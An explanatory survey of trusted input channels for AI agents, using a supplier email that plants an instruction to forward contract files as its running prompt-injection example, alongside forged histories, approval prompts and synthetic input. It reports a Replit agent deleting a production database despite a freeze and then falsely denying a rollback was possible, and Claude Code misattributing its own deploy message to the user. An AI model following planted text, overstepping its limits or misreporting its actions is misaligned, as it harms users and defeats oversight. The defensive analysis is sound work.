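# Trusted input channels for AI agents

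## What a trusted input channel is and why agents need one

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks by calling tools, such as those for searching a mailbox, editing files, running commands or making payments. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model picks the steps. A trusted input channel is a path by which the user's input or decision reaches an enforcing component outside the agent, without the agent being able to create it, alter it or answer for the user. The enforcing component is often a gateway, a program that receives each proposed action and allows it, refuses it or asks the user.

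A mouse click that the operating system has traced to a real device can serve as a trusted input channel, and so can an approval signed with a key on the user's phone. An ordinary chat window is not a trusted channel by itself, because what the user types there goes into the same text as everything else the agent reads.

### A request to summarise an email

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the latest email from a supplier. The email has two paragraphs about a late delivery, then an instruction for any assistant reading it to forward the user's contract files to an outside address.

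The host (the machine and software that run the agent and carry out its actions) builds up a text for the model. It begins with a system prompt, in which the developer sets out the agent's job. The user's request comes next, then the model's own call to the mail tool, and then the tool's result, which is the email with the planted instruction still in it. This text is the conversation history, and it is all the model has to work from. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, write it as

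z = concat(I, O)

where I stands for the trusted instructions (the system prompt and the user's request) and O for untrusted observations such as emails, web pages and tool results. The model computes each next word from the whole of z. A developer can put markers around the email and add a warning that the text between them is only data, but the markers and the warning are just more text in z. They may make the model less likely to follow the planted instruction. Nothing in the computation forces that instruction's influence to zero.

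Suppose the model proposes to forward the files, and a permission check searches the conversation history for evidence that the user wanted this. If the history is intact, the check can find that the user asked only for a summary, which is strong evidence that the user didn't want the files forwarded. But the user might have written "deal with whatever the supplier needs", a normal request to an assistant. The forwarding could then be what the user wants, or only what the supplier or someone impersonating the supplier wants. The history contains both texts but nothing that shows which is the case. If the check is itself a language model, it also reads the planted instruction. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) calls this a circular dependency, because text that can steer the agent can potentially steer the model that judges the agent.

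Some algebra from Alpay and Alpay gives an idea of how much weight falls on the check. Let q be the probability that the forbidden instruction stays visible to the model, δ the most often a model would come up with the forbidden action unprompted, and r the most often a check placed after the model would miss it. For violations that a program can recognise exactly, the probability that a forbidden action runs is at most

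r (q + (1 − q) δ)

When an agent must read an email to summarise it, q is close to 1 unless a filter removes the planted instruction. The bound is then roughly r, so it depends almost entirely on the check. If the check works from the same history as the model, there is no obvious reason to expect r to be small.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The planted instruction is an example of prompt injection, which is text placed in content an agent reads so that the agent follows the text's author instead of its user. The name dates from 2022 and is modelled on "SQL injection", an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is misleading. Developers can prevent SQL injection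 with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the visitor's input goes in, so the database can never run the input as a command. A language model can't separate instructions from data this way, since it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. He thinks developers may never fully stop prompt injection, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

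The deputy comes from a much older story, told in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its home directory to keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no authority to overwrite that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the debugging output replaced the billing information.

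A confused deputy is a program that someone steers into using authority they don't have themselves. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler, which had both its own authority and its user's, and no way to mark which one it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. A user without a token for the billing file could not direct the compiler's output there. In the email example, the agent has the user's authority over the mailbox and the files, while whoever wrote the email chooses the files and the address. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply here because a model picks which of its powers to use after it has read the email, whereas a compiler uses the token its programmer wrote into the code.

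Developers have tried to make the model itself resist prompt injection, through training and through classifiers that look for planted text, but attackers who adapt to a particular defence beat most of these. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by Nasr and colleagues in which such attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences. Newer work, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), still calls the problem "quite far from solved", even though some benchmarks are near saturation.

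Checks outside the model look more promising, though the evidence is thin. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules, on a small open model. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, but that may only mean the attack was poor. The test covered one weak model and one attack template, and the results come from a security company's preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The agent also completed far fewer of its tasks while under attack, 27.1% against 45.2%.

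David C relays a rule from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that has opened the supplier's email would lose the power to forward files, which it doesn't need if it is only writing a summary. The rule fails when the user wants the agent to act on the content. In an example from Narisetty and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to a calendar. The agent must then take a consequential action based on untrusted text. The usual solution is to ask the user, but the user's reply is only as trustworthy as the channel that carries it. This seems to be the strongest reason for wanting a trusted input channel in addition to tighter permissions.

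### How a history can misstate the user's wishes

Planted text is the best-known way for a conversation history to mislead a permission check, but somebody can also alter the stored messages. Many agents save their history between sessions, or accept it from another program, and load it later. *Trusted Message History*, a documentation page for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, warns developers that an agent treats this history as trusted input and that it contains records of tool calls and results as well as conversation. A forged result can misrepresent what a tool returned and so steer the model's next step. In the Python version of the toolkit, some content in a supplied history can start a tool without first calling the model, so the model has no chance to refuse.

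Strands Agents advises developers to build the history inside their own application, keep it in storage that only the application can write to, and treat any other history as untrusted. It offers a filter for developers who must accept history from outside, but warns that the filter blocks only one attack path and leaves injected text and forged results in place.

This is good advice about a narrow problem. In the email example, the application wrote every message itself and stored them all safely. The history would pass even though it contains the planted instruction, because it accurately records what the mail tool returned. Protecting stored messages from tampering keeps the record faithful to what came in, but it doesn't establish who asked for the forwarding.

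An agent can also be wrong about what the user said when no attacker is involved. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking the coding agent to preview an article and list its five worst errors. The agent found five bad typos, wrote itself a message saying they were intentional and asking it to deploy, and then published the draft. When Dwyer questioned this, the agent replied that he had written the message. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) treats the mix-up as a separate fault from hallucination and from missing permission boundaries. This is one developer's account of his own sessions, and it doesn't show how often the fault occurs. Still, if a check had relied on the agent to report whether the user had approved the deployment, the agent would probably have said yes.

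Even when its history is correct, an agent may not follow the instructions in it. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a July 2025 incident in which a Replit coding agent with production credentials erased a live database on the ninth day of a project, although the user had repeatedly told it to freeze the code. The agent then falsely claimed that a rollback was impossible. Nobody had forged or injected anything, but the freeze was only a written instruction, which the model could ignore.

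### Four questions inside "did the user ask for this?"

A gateway that has to decide about the forwarded files needs answers to several things at once, and it helps to keep them apart:

- Who is the user?
- Did a person act, or did software generate the input?
- What did the person ask for?
- Does this action match it?

A channel can answer one of these very well and leave the rest open.

A login or a key can establish a user's identity but conversation cannot, although some models behave as if it could. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models "I am your developer", and all five rejected the bare claim. They then asked each model to devise a test. Claude refused, and ChatGPT asked questions but said the answers could show only what the user knew, not who they were. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote a test, graded the answers and accepted the claimed identity without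 any credential. Qwen and Mistral said afterwards that the new status gave the user no extra privileges, but this is only the models' own account, and the study did not observe any tool use. Abbas and Xu conclude that a component outside the model has to establish identity.

Proper authentication isn't enough to keep an agent within its mandate. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent with valid credentials can exceed it as soon as the check completes. In the email example, the right user is logged in throughout.

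A press on a physical key shows that somebody was at the machine, though it could have been a colleague at an unlocked laptop, and it doesn't show what that person believed they were agreeing to. Checking that a person acted matters more for agents than for most software because some agents operate a computer through its screen and can generate their own keystrokes and clicks, called synthetic input. If an approval button accepts synthetic input, the agent can press it.

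*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes expressed intent, which is the request as stated in trusted input, from inferred intent, which is a program's interpretation of that request. Authorised intent is the part of the interpretation that existing rules permit. For "summarise the latest email from the supplier", the inferred intent might be to open one message and return some text, and the authorised intent might be read access to that message. In this scheme, the interpretation can narrow the agent's permissions but never widen them. This limits the damage from a misinterpretation, though one can still leave in place a permission that the user would have wanted removed.

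A program can check an agent's action against the user's approval only if that approval is specific. If the user approved sending one named file to one named address, the program can compare the proposed action with that record and get a definite answer. An instruction to deal with whatever the supplier needs provides no such record. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that there is no ground truth for whether an action does what the user wanted, so a system can only estimate this and should not call the result verified. Signatures do not help with this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that a key holder signed something, which is routine, from proving that a human understood and intended the particular effect, which remains an open problem. The gap is widest when a person approves a broad goal and a chain of agents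 turns it into commands.

That leaves either a formal proof that the action falls within the original instruction or a person reviewing each consequential action. Vendors have mostly chosen human review. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 production agent systems use approval prompts at runtime. This shows that the prompts are common but not that they work, and the same paper describes single coding tasks that triggered dozens of them. Such frequent requests are likely to cause approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading. An approval prompt is a trusted input channel only if the agent cannot answer it. Even then, the user's approval means little if the agent wrote the prompt and described its own action wrongly.

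### Hashes, keys and protected paths

Hashing, a tool much older than AI agents, turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share one. Hashing the exact action (forward this file to this address) produces an action digest. If the approval contains the digest, a gateway can refuse the action when the file or the address has changed since the user looked. The approval is then valid only for the exact action the user approved, a property called binding. But anyone can compute a hash, including the agent, so the digest alone is not evidence that the user agreed to anything.

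For that one needs a secret. A message authentication code is a tag computed from a message m and a key k that the sender and the checker share:

t = MAC(k, m)

The checker recomputes the tag and compares it with the one it received. A match shows that someone holding k produced the message, so the scheme fails if the agent can get k. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a gateway design, gives each user a key of this kind. Because the sender and the checker both hold k, either could have made the tag. A digital signature removes that weakness by using two keys. The user signs with a private key, and the gateway checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures.

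A passkey is a private key held by the user's device that signs a request after a touch, a PIN or a biometric check. The signature is therefore evidence of who the user is and, to a fair degree, that a person acted. Other software determines what the person saw before touching the device. With trusted rendering, trusted code generates the text of the approval request from the real action, rather than from the agent's description.

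None of this stops replay, the use of one valid approval a second time. The common defence is a nonce, a number used once. In the scheme that UT Austin teaches, an approval record contains the action digest, the authenticated approver, the time of issue, an expiry time fifteen minutes later and a random nonce. Just before the action runs, the program checks the time, recomputes the digest and marks the nonce as used. It also checks that circumstances haven't changed, for instance that the list of recipients is the same as when the user saw it. If anything has changed, the program stops and prepares a new request, and it never treats an approver's absence as consent.

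The decision also has to get from the person to the gateway. A trusted path is a protected connection between a person and trusted code that other software can neither imitate nor intercept. The *trusted path* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, adds that only the user or the system's security functions can activate it. NIST's *Secure channel* entry describes a protected link between two components, with replay protection and not necessarily a person at either end. It is also called a "trusted channel", so people easily confuse it with a trusted path, but even a perfect secure channel does not stop an agent from sending an approval it invented. Designers who doubt that the user's computer can offer a trusted path sometimes send the request out-of-band, over a separate route that the agent does not control, such as the user's phone.

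Finally, every consequential action must pass through the gateway, a condition called complete mediation. The principle is familiar but harder to apply to agents because, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes, a single agent action may trigger effects across tools, other agents and outside services. In an example from the UT Austin slides, a grading program contacts the university's course system directly. This is not a tool call, so no permission rule in the agent's host applies to it. The same problem can arise with the forwarded contract files. If the gateway guards the mail tool but the agent can also send mail from a command line, the request may never reach the gateway, and carefully signing the user's approvals would not prevent this.

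## Operating systems that grant access only on a real click

Phones and desktop computers had a version of this problem before AI agents existed. When an application requests camera access, the operating system has to determine whether the user wants to allow it, without relying on the application to report it.

Around 2012, there were two common ways to give applications access to resources such as the camera. Android showed a list of permissions when the user installed an application, and once the user agreed, the application could use everything on the list at any time. Apple's iOS showed a prompt the first time an application wanted a resource. In *User-Driven Access Control*, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012) objected that users see the list too early to judge it, and that the prompt often appears just after the user has pressed the application's own camera button, so it seems pointless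 and people learn to dismiss it. They proposed treating the button press itself as the permission.

To grant access only on a real click, the operating system has to control the button. An application can reserve a place for it in its window, but a separate privileged program, called a resource monitor, draws the button and receives the click. Each resource, such as the camera or the clipboard, has its own monitor, and applications can reach the resource only through that monitor. Roesner and colleagues call these buttons access control gadgets and built them into ServiceOS, a research system that isolates applications from one another.

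### One photograph, step by step

Suppose a photo application wants to let the user take a picture.

1. The application asks the kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls the screen and the devices) to place a button at some position in its window. The request names the resource, "camera", and the type of button, "take-picture".
2. The kernel checks whether this application may show the button. An application with its own window may. An advertisement embedded in that window may not, unless every application around it allows it, because users could easily think they were granting access to the application and not to the advertiser.
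3. The kernel starts the camera monitor and hands it that patch of the screen. The application can't change the pixels there.
4. The button becomes active only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. If something covers part of it, or it moves, the kernel switches it off.
5. The user clicks. The kernel receives the click from the physical mouse or touchscreen and passes it to the camera monitor, with an identifier for the application.
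6. The monitor takes one picture immediately, and the kernel delivers it to the application.

The application receives the photograph without getting access to the camera, because an application with permission to take one picture could wait until the camera pointed at something more interesting. Video recording needs longer access, so the monitor stores a permission and removes it when the user stops recording or closes the application.

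A malicious application can still draw a fake camera button. No monitor is attached to the fake, so clicking it grants nothing, and the user doesn't need to tell it from the real one.

The same design includes a file picker. In the supplier email example, an agent inside a mail application could make the picker appear after reading the planted instruction, but it could not choose the contract files itself. This holds only if the agent has no other way to reach the files and the kernel can tell a physical click from synthetic input. The design also does not control where a file goes after the user picks it. Roesner and colleagues leave that out of scope, along with users who trust the wrong application, and they assume nobody has compromised the kernel.

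### What Roesner and colleagues measured

The researchers began with 631 publicly known security bugs in Chrome and Firefox. Most were memory errors and failures of isolation, which a system-owned button would not prevent. Another 70 involved access to resources such as the user's files, clipboard or stored form entries. By the researchers' own classification, the design would rule out 36 of 44 such bugs in Chrome (82%) and 25 of 26 in Firefox (96%). These figures come from reading bug reports, not from attacking the prototype.

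In seven of the nine remaining bugs, one application attacks another through content that passes between them, for example when the user pastes text that contains a hidden script. The paste itself is a real user action. The design mostly doesn't address this class of bug, which is the one that most resembles prompt injection.

The researchers also examined the 50 most popular paid and 50 most popular free Android applications of November 2011 and found 143 uses of sensitive resources. Of these uses, 62% followed directly from something the user did, and 91 of the 100 applications needed only this kind of access for their intended functions. Four of the remaining nine could manage with a button that schedules access, say for a backup every 12 hours, or with a display that another application controls. The other five needed permanent access.

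In an online survey of 139 people, over 40% wrongly believed that applications could see the clipboard only when the user pasted. In another online survey, of 186 people, most thought an application could not use the camera or send a text message before they pressed the relevant button, and more thought it should not be able to. Respondents were less strict about location. Both samples were overwhelmingly male, so the exact percentages may not apply to other people. Neither survey had participants use the system-owned buttons in ordinary work. The claim that these buttons don't disrupt people rests mainly on the argument that they replace buttons people already press.

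Adding the camera button took only about 20 lines of code in a browser and 25 in Microsoft Word. Developers give up some control over the button's appearance, because an application that could restyle it freely could also disguise it. Among the Android controls that Roesner and colleagues examined, 73% differed from a standard form only in colour or size.

### Overlays and clickjacking

In clickjacking, an attacker arranges the screen so that the user clicks a sensitive control while believing they are clicking something else. The attacker can cover the control's label with an overlay (anything drawn on top of another program's window), make the control transparent, or have it appear just as the user is about to click. Checking that the input is physical does not stop any of these attacks, because the user physically makes the click.

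*Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) traces the problem to sensitive controls that appear out of context. The paper's attacks on web users succeeded between 43% and 98% of the time, and some gave access to a victim's webcam or email. The full-visibility rules and 200-millisecond delay in ServiceOS are meant to stop this kind of attack.

An older research design, the EROS Trusted Window System, let applications draw their own copy and paste buttons while the kernel controlled only the cursor, which displayed the true function of the button beneath it. Roesner and colleagues tested this design with the 139 people in their first survey. Of these, 61% reported not noticing the cursor's text, and only 44% of those who did notice it reported seeing that it sometimes contradicted the button. Attacks using misleading buttons worked in 87% of trials, and mentioning the cursor text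 in the instructions made no significant difference. These results are discouraging for approval prompts because they suggest that a truthful description does little good beside a misleading button.

Controlling the whole button may not be enough either. The World Wide Web Consortium drafted browser protections that build on a defence by Huang and colleagues. *Clickjacking Revisited* describes five attacks that bypass these protections entirely by exploiting human perception, with success rates from 20% to 99%. Most of the defences it considers either harm usability too much or don't protect well enough. The attacks targeted the browser proposal, not ServiceOS, but they exploit an assumption behind both, that people have seen a control if it has been in plain view.

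A malicious developer can also trick users into clicking a genuine button by disguising what it does. Roesner and colleagues give the example of a tic-tac-toe game whose circles are real location buttons. They argue that permission prompts are open to the same trick, and that such deception at least exposes the developer to legal action. This argument is weaker when a stranger's email has steered an agent, because the agent's developer may have done nothing wrong.

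### Overhaul: access shortly after input

System-owned buttons work only on an operating system that provides them and in applications that use them. *AUDACIOUS* (Ringer, Grossman and Roesner, 2016) addresses the problem of unmodified operating systems. *Overhaul* (Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, 2016) instead modifies Linux and its display software and leaves applications unchanged. It protects the camera, microphone, clipboard and screen contents, and grants or denies access to them based on timing.

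Suppose the user's last physical click or keystroke reached an application at time t, and the application asks for the microphone at time t + n. Overhaul allows this if

n < δ

where δ is a fixed limit. Onarlioglu and colleagues found that limits under one second sometimes blocked legitimate programs, and settled on two. The display software discards synthetic input before it can count, and ignores clicks on windows that have only just appeared. When Overhaul grants access to a device, it shows an alert with a picture that the user chose in advance, so that other programs can't easily fake one.

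Overhaul treats an application's opening of the microphone just after a click as a result of that click. It doesn't identify what the user clicked, so pressing "next page" makes the microphone available for two seconds, just as pressing "record" does. Onarlioglu and colleagues accept that this approach is strictly weaker than system-owned buttons and rely on the alert to expose misuse.

In a test of Overhaul's alert, a hidden program tried to use the camera while each of 46 computer science students was searching the web. Overhaul blocked the program and displayed the alert. Of the students, 24 stopped at once to report it, 16 mentioned it when asked afterwards, and 6 noticed nothing unusual. This was a single alert in a laboratory, and people who see one with every video call would probably pay less attention. Overhaul shows no alert for clipboard access, because it would appear too often.

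In another test, one of the three researchers ran home-made spyware for 21 days on two of their own computers. It collected passwords and pictures of bank details on the unprotected machine and nothing on the machine with Overhaul. Overhaul therefore did well against software that hides in the background, but the test is little evidence of how it would handle a malicious program that the user is clicking on, which the timing rule would let through.

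The rule also blocks some legitimate uses. Among 58 ordinary applications, some screenshot tools lost their delayed-shot option under Overhaul because the permission expired before the picture was due. Overhaul can't support scheduled tasks either.

Overhaul could give an agent access that the user didn't intend, and could also block access that the user asked for. Programs pass work to one another, so Overhaul copies the time of a program's last input to any program it starts or sends a message to, including through a command-line terminal. If a user types a request to an agent in a terminal and presses Enter, whatever the agent launches can access the screen and clipboard for two seconds, even if the request was about something else. A minute later, the agent couldn't take a screenshot that the user had explicitly asked for. *AWare*, a later design, tries to tie requests for sensors to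 particular input events, which is closer to what agents need.

### Not-a-Bot: evidence of a person with each message

A remote server has even less evidence that a person sent a message, since it has no access to the sender's keyboard. In *Not-a-Bot*, Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2009) wanted mail servers to distinguish messages sent by people from those sent by malware on infected machines. They assumed that the operating system and every application on the sender's machine might be compromised.

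They put a small program called an attester underneath the operating system, where it can watch the keyboard and mouse. A security chip releases the attester's signing key only if its code is unchanged since installation. When a mail program wants to send a message, it gives the attester a digest of the whole message. If the user has touched the keyboard or mouse recently enough, the attester returns the tuple

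⟨d, n, δₘ, δₖ, σ, C⟩

Here d is the digest, n is a nonce, δₘ and δₖ are the times since the last mouse and keyboard activity, σ is a signature over these four values, and C is a certificate showing that the attester is genuine. The mail server checks the signature and the digest, and rejects replays.

To estimate the effect, Gummadi and colleagues combined a month of keyboard and mouse records from 328 Intel users with recorded spam and attack traffic. They assumed a bot that waits for the user to become active and then claims attestations for its own messages. Even against this bot, the system cut the spam getting past a filter by more than 92% without losing any legitimate email. It also identified more than 89% of automated requests in simulated attacks on web servers and more than 87% of fraudulent advertising clicks.

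These numbers depend on the harm coming from volume. The attester infers from recent activity that a person meant to send this message, and the inference is wrong whenever the person was typing something else. Gummadi and colleagues admit this and limit the damage by spacing attestations at least a second apart. That limit severely hampers a spammer who needs to send tens of thousands of messages. But an agent steered by the supplier's email needs to send the contract files only once, and could do it while the user is typing a shopping list. The attestation would be valid and bound to the exact message, but the user would never have seen that message.

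Gummadi and colleagues considered two stronger forms of evidence. The attester could take over the screen and ask the user about each message, but they rejected this as annoying and likely to produce approval fatigue. It could also compare each message with the user's recent typing and raise an alarm if less than, say, 60% matched. They rejected this because people switch windows and edit as they go. The comparison would hardly work at all with an agent, since the agent writes the message.

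### Secure attention keys and protected hardware

Asking the user directly requires a screen that other software cannot fake. The user can summon one with a secure attention key, a key combination that the kernel reserves for itself, such as Ctrl-Alt-Del on Windows. An application can draw a perfect copy of a login window, but it can't intercept the combination, so a user who presses it knows that the next screen comes from the system. Roesner and colleagues suggest using the combination to open a panel where people can see and revoke permissions. They extend the idea to ordinary shortcuts, so that the kernel detects Ctrl-V and releases the clipboard's contents to the application in use.

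The key only works if people remember to press it, and it protects the route to the system's screen but provides no information about the action under discussion. The whole operating system must also be trustworthy. Onarlioglu and colleagues assume, for instance, that malicious code never runs with administrator rights. Some users give their coding agents those rights, and such an agent could in principle replace the software that checks the clicks.

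Designers who don't want to rely on the operating system have to build the trusted path beneath it. Zhou and colleagues did this for ordinary x86 computers in 2012 using a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs below the operating system and can control which programs reach which devices. If the hypervisor reserves the keyboard and display for one trusted program, a compromised operating system can't read or forge what passes between that program and the user. Their approach is general, whereas many other designs protect only one device or one use. One example is Not-a-Bot's attester, which has about 500 lines of code on top of some 30,000 for its stripped-down kernel and hypervisor.

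Having less trusted code is an advantage because people can check 30,000 lines more thoroughly than several million. The drawback is usually compatibility, since designs that bypass the operating system often need changes to applications and drivers. This may be one reason most computers still lack a general trusted path of this kind.

### One click and a task with many steps

These systems work best when a click and its effect are close together. Roesner and colleagues note that taking a picture or recording a video is tied to something the user does on the screen, so the system can grant only the access needed, and only for as long as needed. They contrast this with scheduled and permanent access, which are not tied to anything the user is doing at the time. The Android study *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* similarly concludes that interactive uses may need no separate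 permission dialog, while background uses should have their own authorisation.

Most of what an agent does is background use in this sense. A user who asks it to sort out a late delivery clicks once, and the agent may then search old messages, open a contract, check a calendar and write to two people. The user couldn't have listed these steps beforehand, and the agent may not have known them until it read the supplier's reply. The finding that 95 of 100 applications could do without permanent access dates from when people pressed the buttons themselves, so it is weak evidence that agents could too.

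Requiring a click for every step would again tie each grant of access to a user's action, but it would bring back the interruptions that system-owned buttons were supposed to remove. A permanent permission avoids the interruptions but gives a planted instruction the same access as the user's request. Roesner and colleagues' button for several resources at once doesn't solve this, because the system fixes the combinations in advance (camera with location, for example) to stop applications from adding whatever they like. Roesner's later dissertation considers settings where users rarely give explicit input and access lasts a long time, which is closer to an agent's situation. Another approach is to grant permissions for a whole task.

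Not-a-Bot offers a rough form of delegated approval for scripts that send email. The user presses a reserved key combination and enters a number, and the attester stores that many approvals for the script. The attester attaches an approval to each message after the script writes it, so the user approves a number of emails without seeing their text. Malicious software that impersonates the script can also use up the approvals. Gummadi and colleagues offer no way to prevent this, though the user can find out afterwards that some are missing.

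## Telling physical keystrokes from software-generated ones

System-owned buttons and Overhaul both rely on the operating system to recognise synthetic input and ignore it. This gets harder when the user has allowed an agent to move the mouse and type, often through the same permission that accessibility tools need, because blocking all synthetic input would stop the agent from working. The host has to let the agent type in a spreadsheet but not in the window where the user decides whether the agent may forward the contract files.

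A host can often determine where an event entered the system, but inferring from this that a person pressed the key requires further assumptions, some of which are weak.

### From the key to the application

When someone presses a key, the keyboard sends a report over USB or Bluetooth as a human interface device (HID), a standard category that also covers mice and game controllers. A driver turns the report into a key event. The window system, which manages the windows and tracks which one is in use, puts the event in a queue for the right application to read.

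Software can insert an event at several points along this path. The crudest method inserts it at the very end. On Windows, a program can post a false Enter keypress message to another program. Raymond Chen (2025) compares this to a prank call in *You can’t simulate keyboard input with PostMessage, revisited*. The message bypasses the input queue, so a program that also monitors that queue can detect that the keystroke is missing.

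A program can also insert the event one stage earlier, in the window system. Windows provides the SendInput function for this, and Apple's *Quartz Event Services* documents a similar facility for macOS. Chen notes that Windows treats such input like hardware input, although other programs can detect it by a flag.

A program can also create a virtual keyboard. Apple's *Creating virtual devices* describes a virtual HID as a software implementation of a device, which the system treats like any other external peripheral. Developers need a special entitlement from Apple to use one. According to a reply on Apple's developer forum, in *Supported way to expose an iPhone+controller as a macOS gamepad*, this restriction is deliberate because attackers could use virtual devices against the system.

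Finally, a physical device can do the typing. A USB Rubber Ducky looks like a memory stick but registers as a keyboard and types a stored script. *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (Lotto, Marchiori and Conti, 2026) describes how the criminal group FIN7 mailed malicious USB devices to employees of transport, insurance and defence organisations. The devices typed commands that installed malware. An operating system would be correct to label these keystrokes as hardware input, even though no person typed them.

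### How operating systems mark synthetic input

Windows marks synthetic input in at least two ways, which can conflict. Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)* lists one flag for keystrokes injected by any process and another for those injected by a process at a lower integrity level (roughly, a less trusted one). Microsoft's *INPUT_MESSAGE_ORIGIN_ID* describes a newer label, available since Windows 8, that sorts input into hardware, injected, system and unidentified. But the "hardware" category also includes input injected by any application with the UIAccess attribute, which is meant for accessibility software. Going by the documentation, a keystroke from such an application could be flagged as injected and still be labeled as hardware. A gateway that relied on the newer label would accept an approval injected by an agent with UIAccess.

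Android goes further and lets applications check whether an event came from the system's input dispatcher. Each event carries a message authentication code, and *Add verifyInputEvent api to InputDispatcher* (Vishniakou, 2020) added the check. The result contains only the details that the system can confirm, such as the time and the device (Android Developers, *VerifiedInputEvent*). *Verify KeyEvents in IME* (Singh, 2024) extended the check to some keystrokes on their way to the on-screen keyboard, because a malicious application could fabricate them.

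This protects well against forged events, but an authentic event isn't necessarily a physical one. In source code from the Android Open Source Project (2010), a "trusted" source is either a directly attached device or an application with permission to inject events across the whole system, so an agent with that permission would qualify. The verified details do include whether an accessibility service generated or modified the event. For touches, they also include whether another window was covering part of the application's window, which helps against clickjacking.

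Apple documents separate macOS tables for the state of hardware event sources and the combined state of all sources in the login session. A program could compare the two to see whether a key is down in the hardware table. A virtual device would presumably count as hardware, since the system treats it as a peripheral.

Browsers make a similar distinction for web pages. An event's isTrusted property is false if a script on the page created the event and true if the browser did. But a browser also creates an event when another program sends it a synthetic keystroke, so the property does little to help detect an agent that operates the browser from outside.

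### Witnessd: looking for the same keystroke twice

*Witnessd* (Condrey, 2026) compares two records of keyboard input instead of relying on a label. Condrey designed the system to give writers evidence that they typed a document themselves. Its dual-source check monitors both the events that applications receive and the events that arrive from USB and Bluetooth devices before the window system handles them. The check validates a keystroke if it appears in both streams within 50 milliseconds.

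Suppose an agent uses SendInput to press Enter on an approval request. The keystroke appears in the application stream but not in the device stream, so the check fails. If the user presses Enter, the keystroke appears in both streams, normally within 10 milliseconds. The longer limit allows for delays on a busy machine and for the 1 to 8 milliseconds between a computer's checks of a USB keyboard.

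Condrey's claim that defeating the check requires control of the kernel seems too strong. A virtual device also produces device-level events, and the forum reply calls Apple's interface for creating one a standard user-space API, meaning that an ordinary program can use it once it has the entitlement. Unless Witnessd can distinguish virtual devices from real ones, which the paper doesn't discuss, keystrokes from such a program would probably appear in both streams. Keystrokes from a Rubber Ducky probably would too. Condrey lists an "attested keyboard", presumably one that can prove its identity to the computer, for cases where the input itself is untrusted, but gives no design for it.

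The device stream may not be stable either. A developer's post, *macOS 26.4 Beta*, reports that a test version of macOS rerouted events from the built-in keyboard, so some third-party drivers stopped receiving them. External keyboards still worked. A similar change could make a dual-source check reject the user's own typing after an update.

Most of the evaluation in the paper concerns another part of Witnessd, the jitter seal. For each keystroke i, the program computes a number xᵢ from a secret key, the keystroke's position in the sequence, a hash of the document at that moment, the time and some details of the typing. It then delays the keystroke by

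Jᵢ = 500 + (xᵢ mod 2500) microseconds

which is too short for the typist to notice. Someone who holds the key can recompute the delays later and check that they fit the document's successive versions. A forger without the key has to guess them. If the forger can make q attempts to find the key, the probability of forging n keystrokes is at most

q / 2²⁵⁶ + (1/2500)ⁿ

In Condrey's trials, all 1,000 genuine records passed and all 30,000 forged ones failed, as expected if he implemented the cryptography correctly. But anyone with the key can compute valid delays without touching a keyboard, so the seal is only as reliable as the program that decides which keystrokes to seal. The dual-source check is supposed to make that decision, but Condrey reports no separate result for it, and his counts of software tests by component don't list it.

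### What carries over from documents to agents

Comparing two streams also suits approvals well. A gateway could accept an approval only if the keystroke also arrived from a device. The same comparison should work in principle for mouse clicks, which Witnessd doesn't cover. Sealing a keystroke with a hash of the document resembles binding an approval to an action digest.

The seal is strong because a document contains thousands of keystrokes, but it is weaker for a single keypress. When a user presses one key to approve (n = 1), under the bound, a forger has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of guessing the delay. A gateway would do better to use an ordinary signature or authentication code for such approvals.

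The purposes also differ. Witnessd is for disputes after the fact, and Condrey accepts that a capable attacker can forge its evidence. He wants to force anyone who doubts a document to make a specific claim that forensic examiners can test, such as that someone set back the clock on a certain machine between 14:00 and 14:47. A gateway has to decide before the files leave, because working out afterwards how the deception must have happened doesn't undo the transfer.

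Witnessd also guards against a different party, the document's writer, who controls the machine and may want to deceive a sceptical reader. With an agent, the user is honest and the software on the machine is suspect. The user's cooperation makes some things easier, but the agent must not be able to read the secret key or change the program that compares the streams.

### OAMAC: asking how a program started

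*OAMAC* (Mohammed and Orak, 2026) describes an access control system for Linux that restricts what a program may do according to how it started. The system doesn't use input devices at all. Mohammed and Orak argue that the Linux kernel doesn't give its security checks reliable information about whether an input event was physical or virtual, and that guessing from the hardware would be fragile and vary between platforms.

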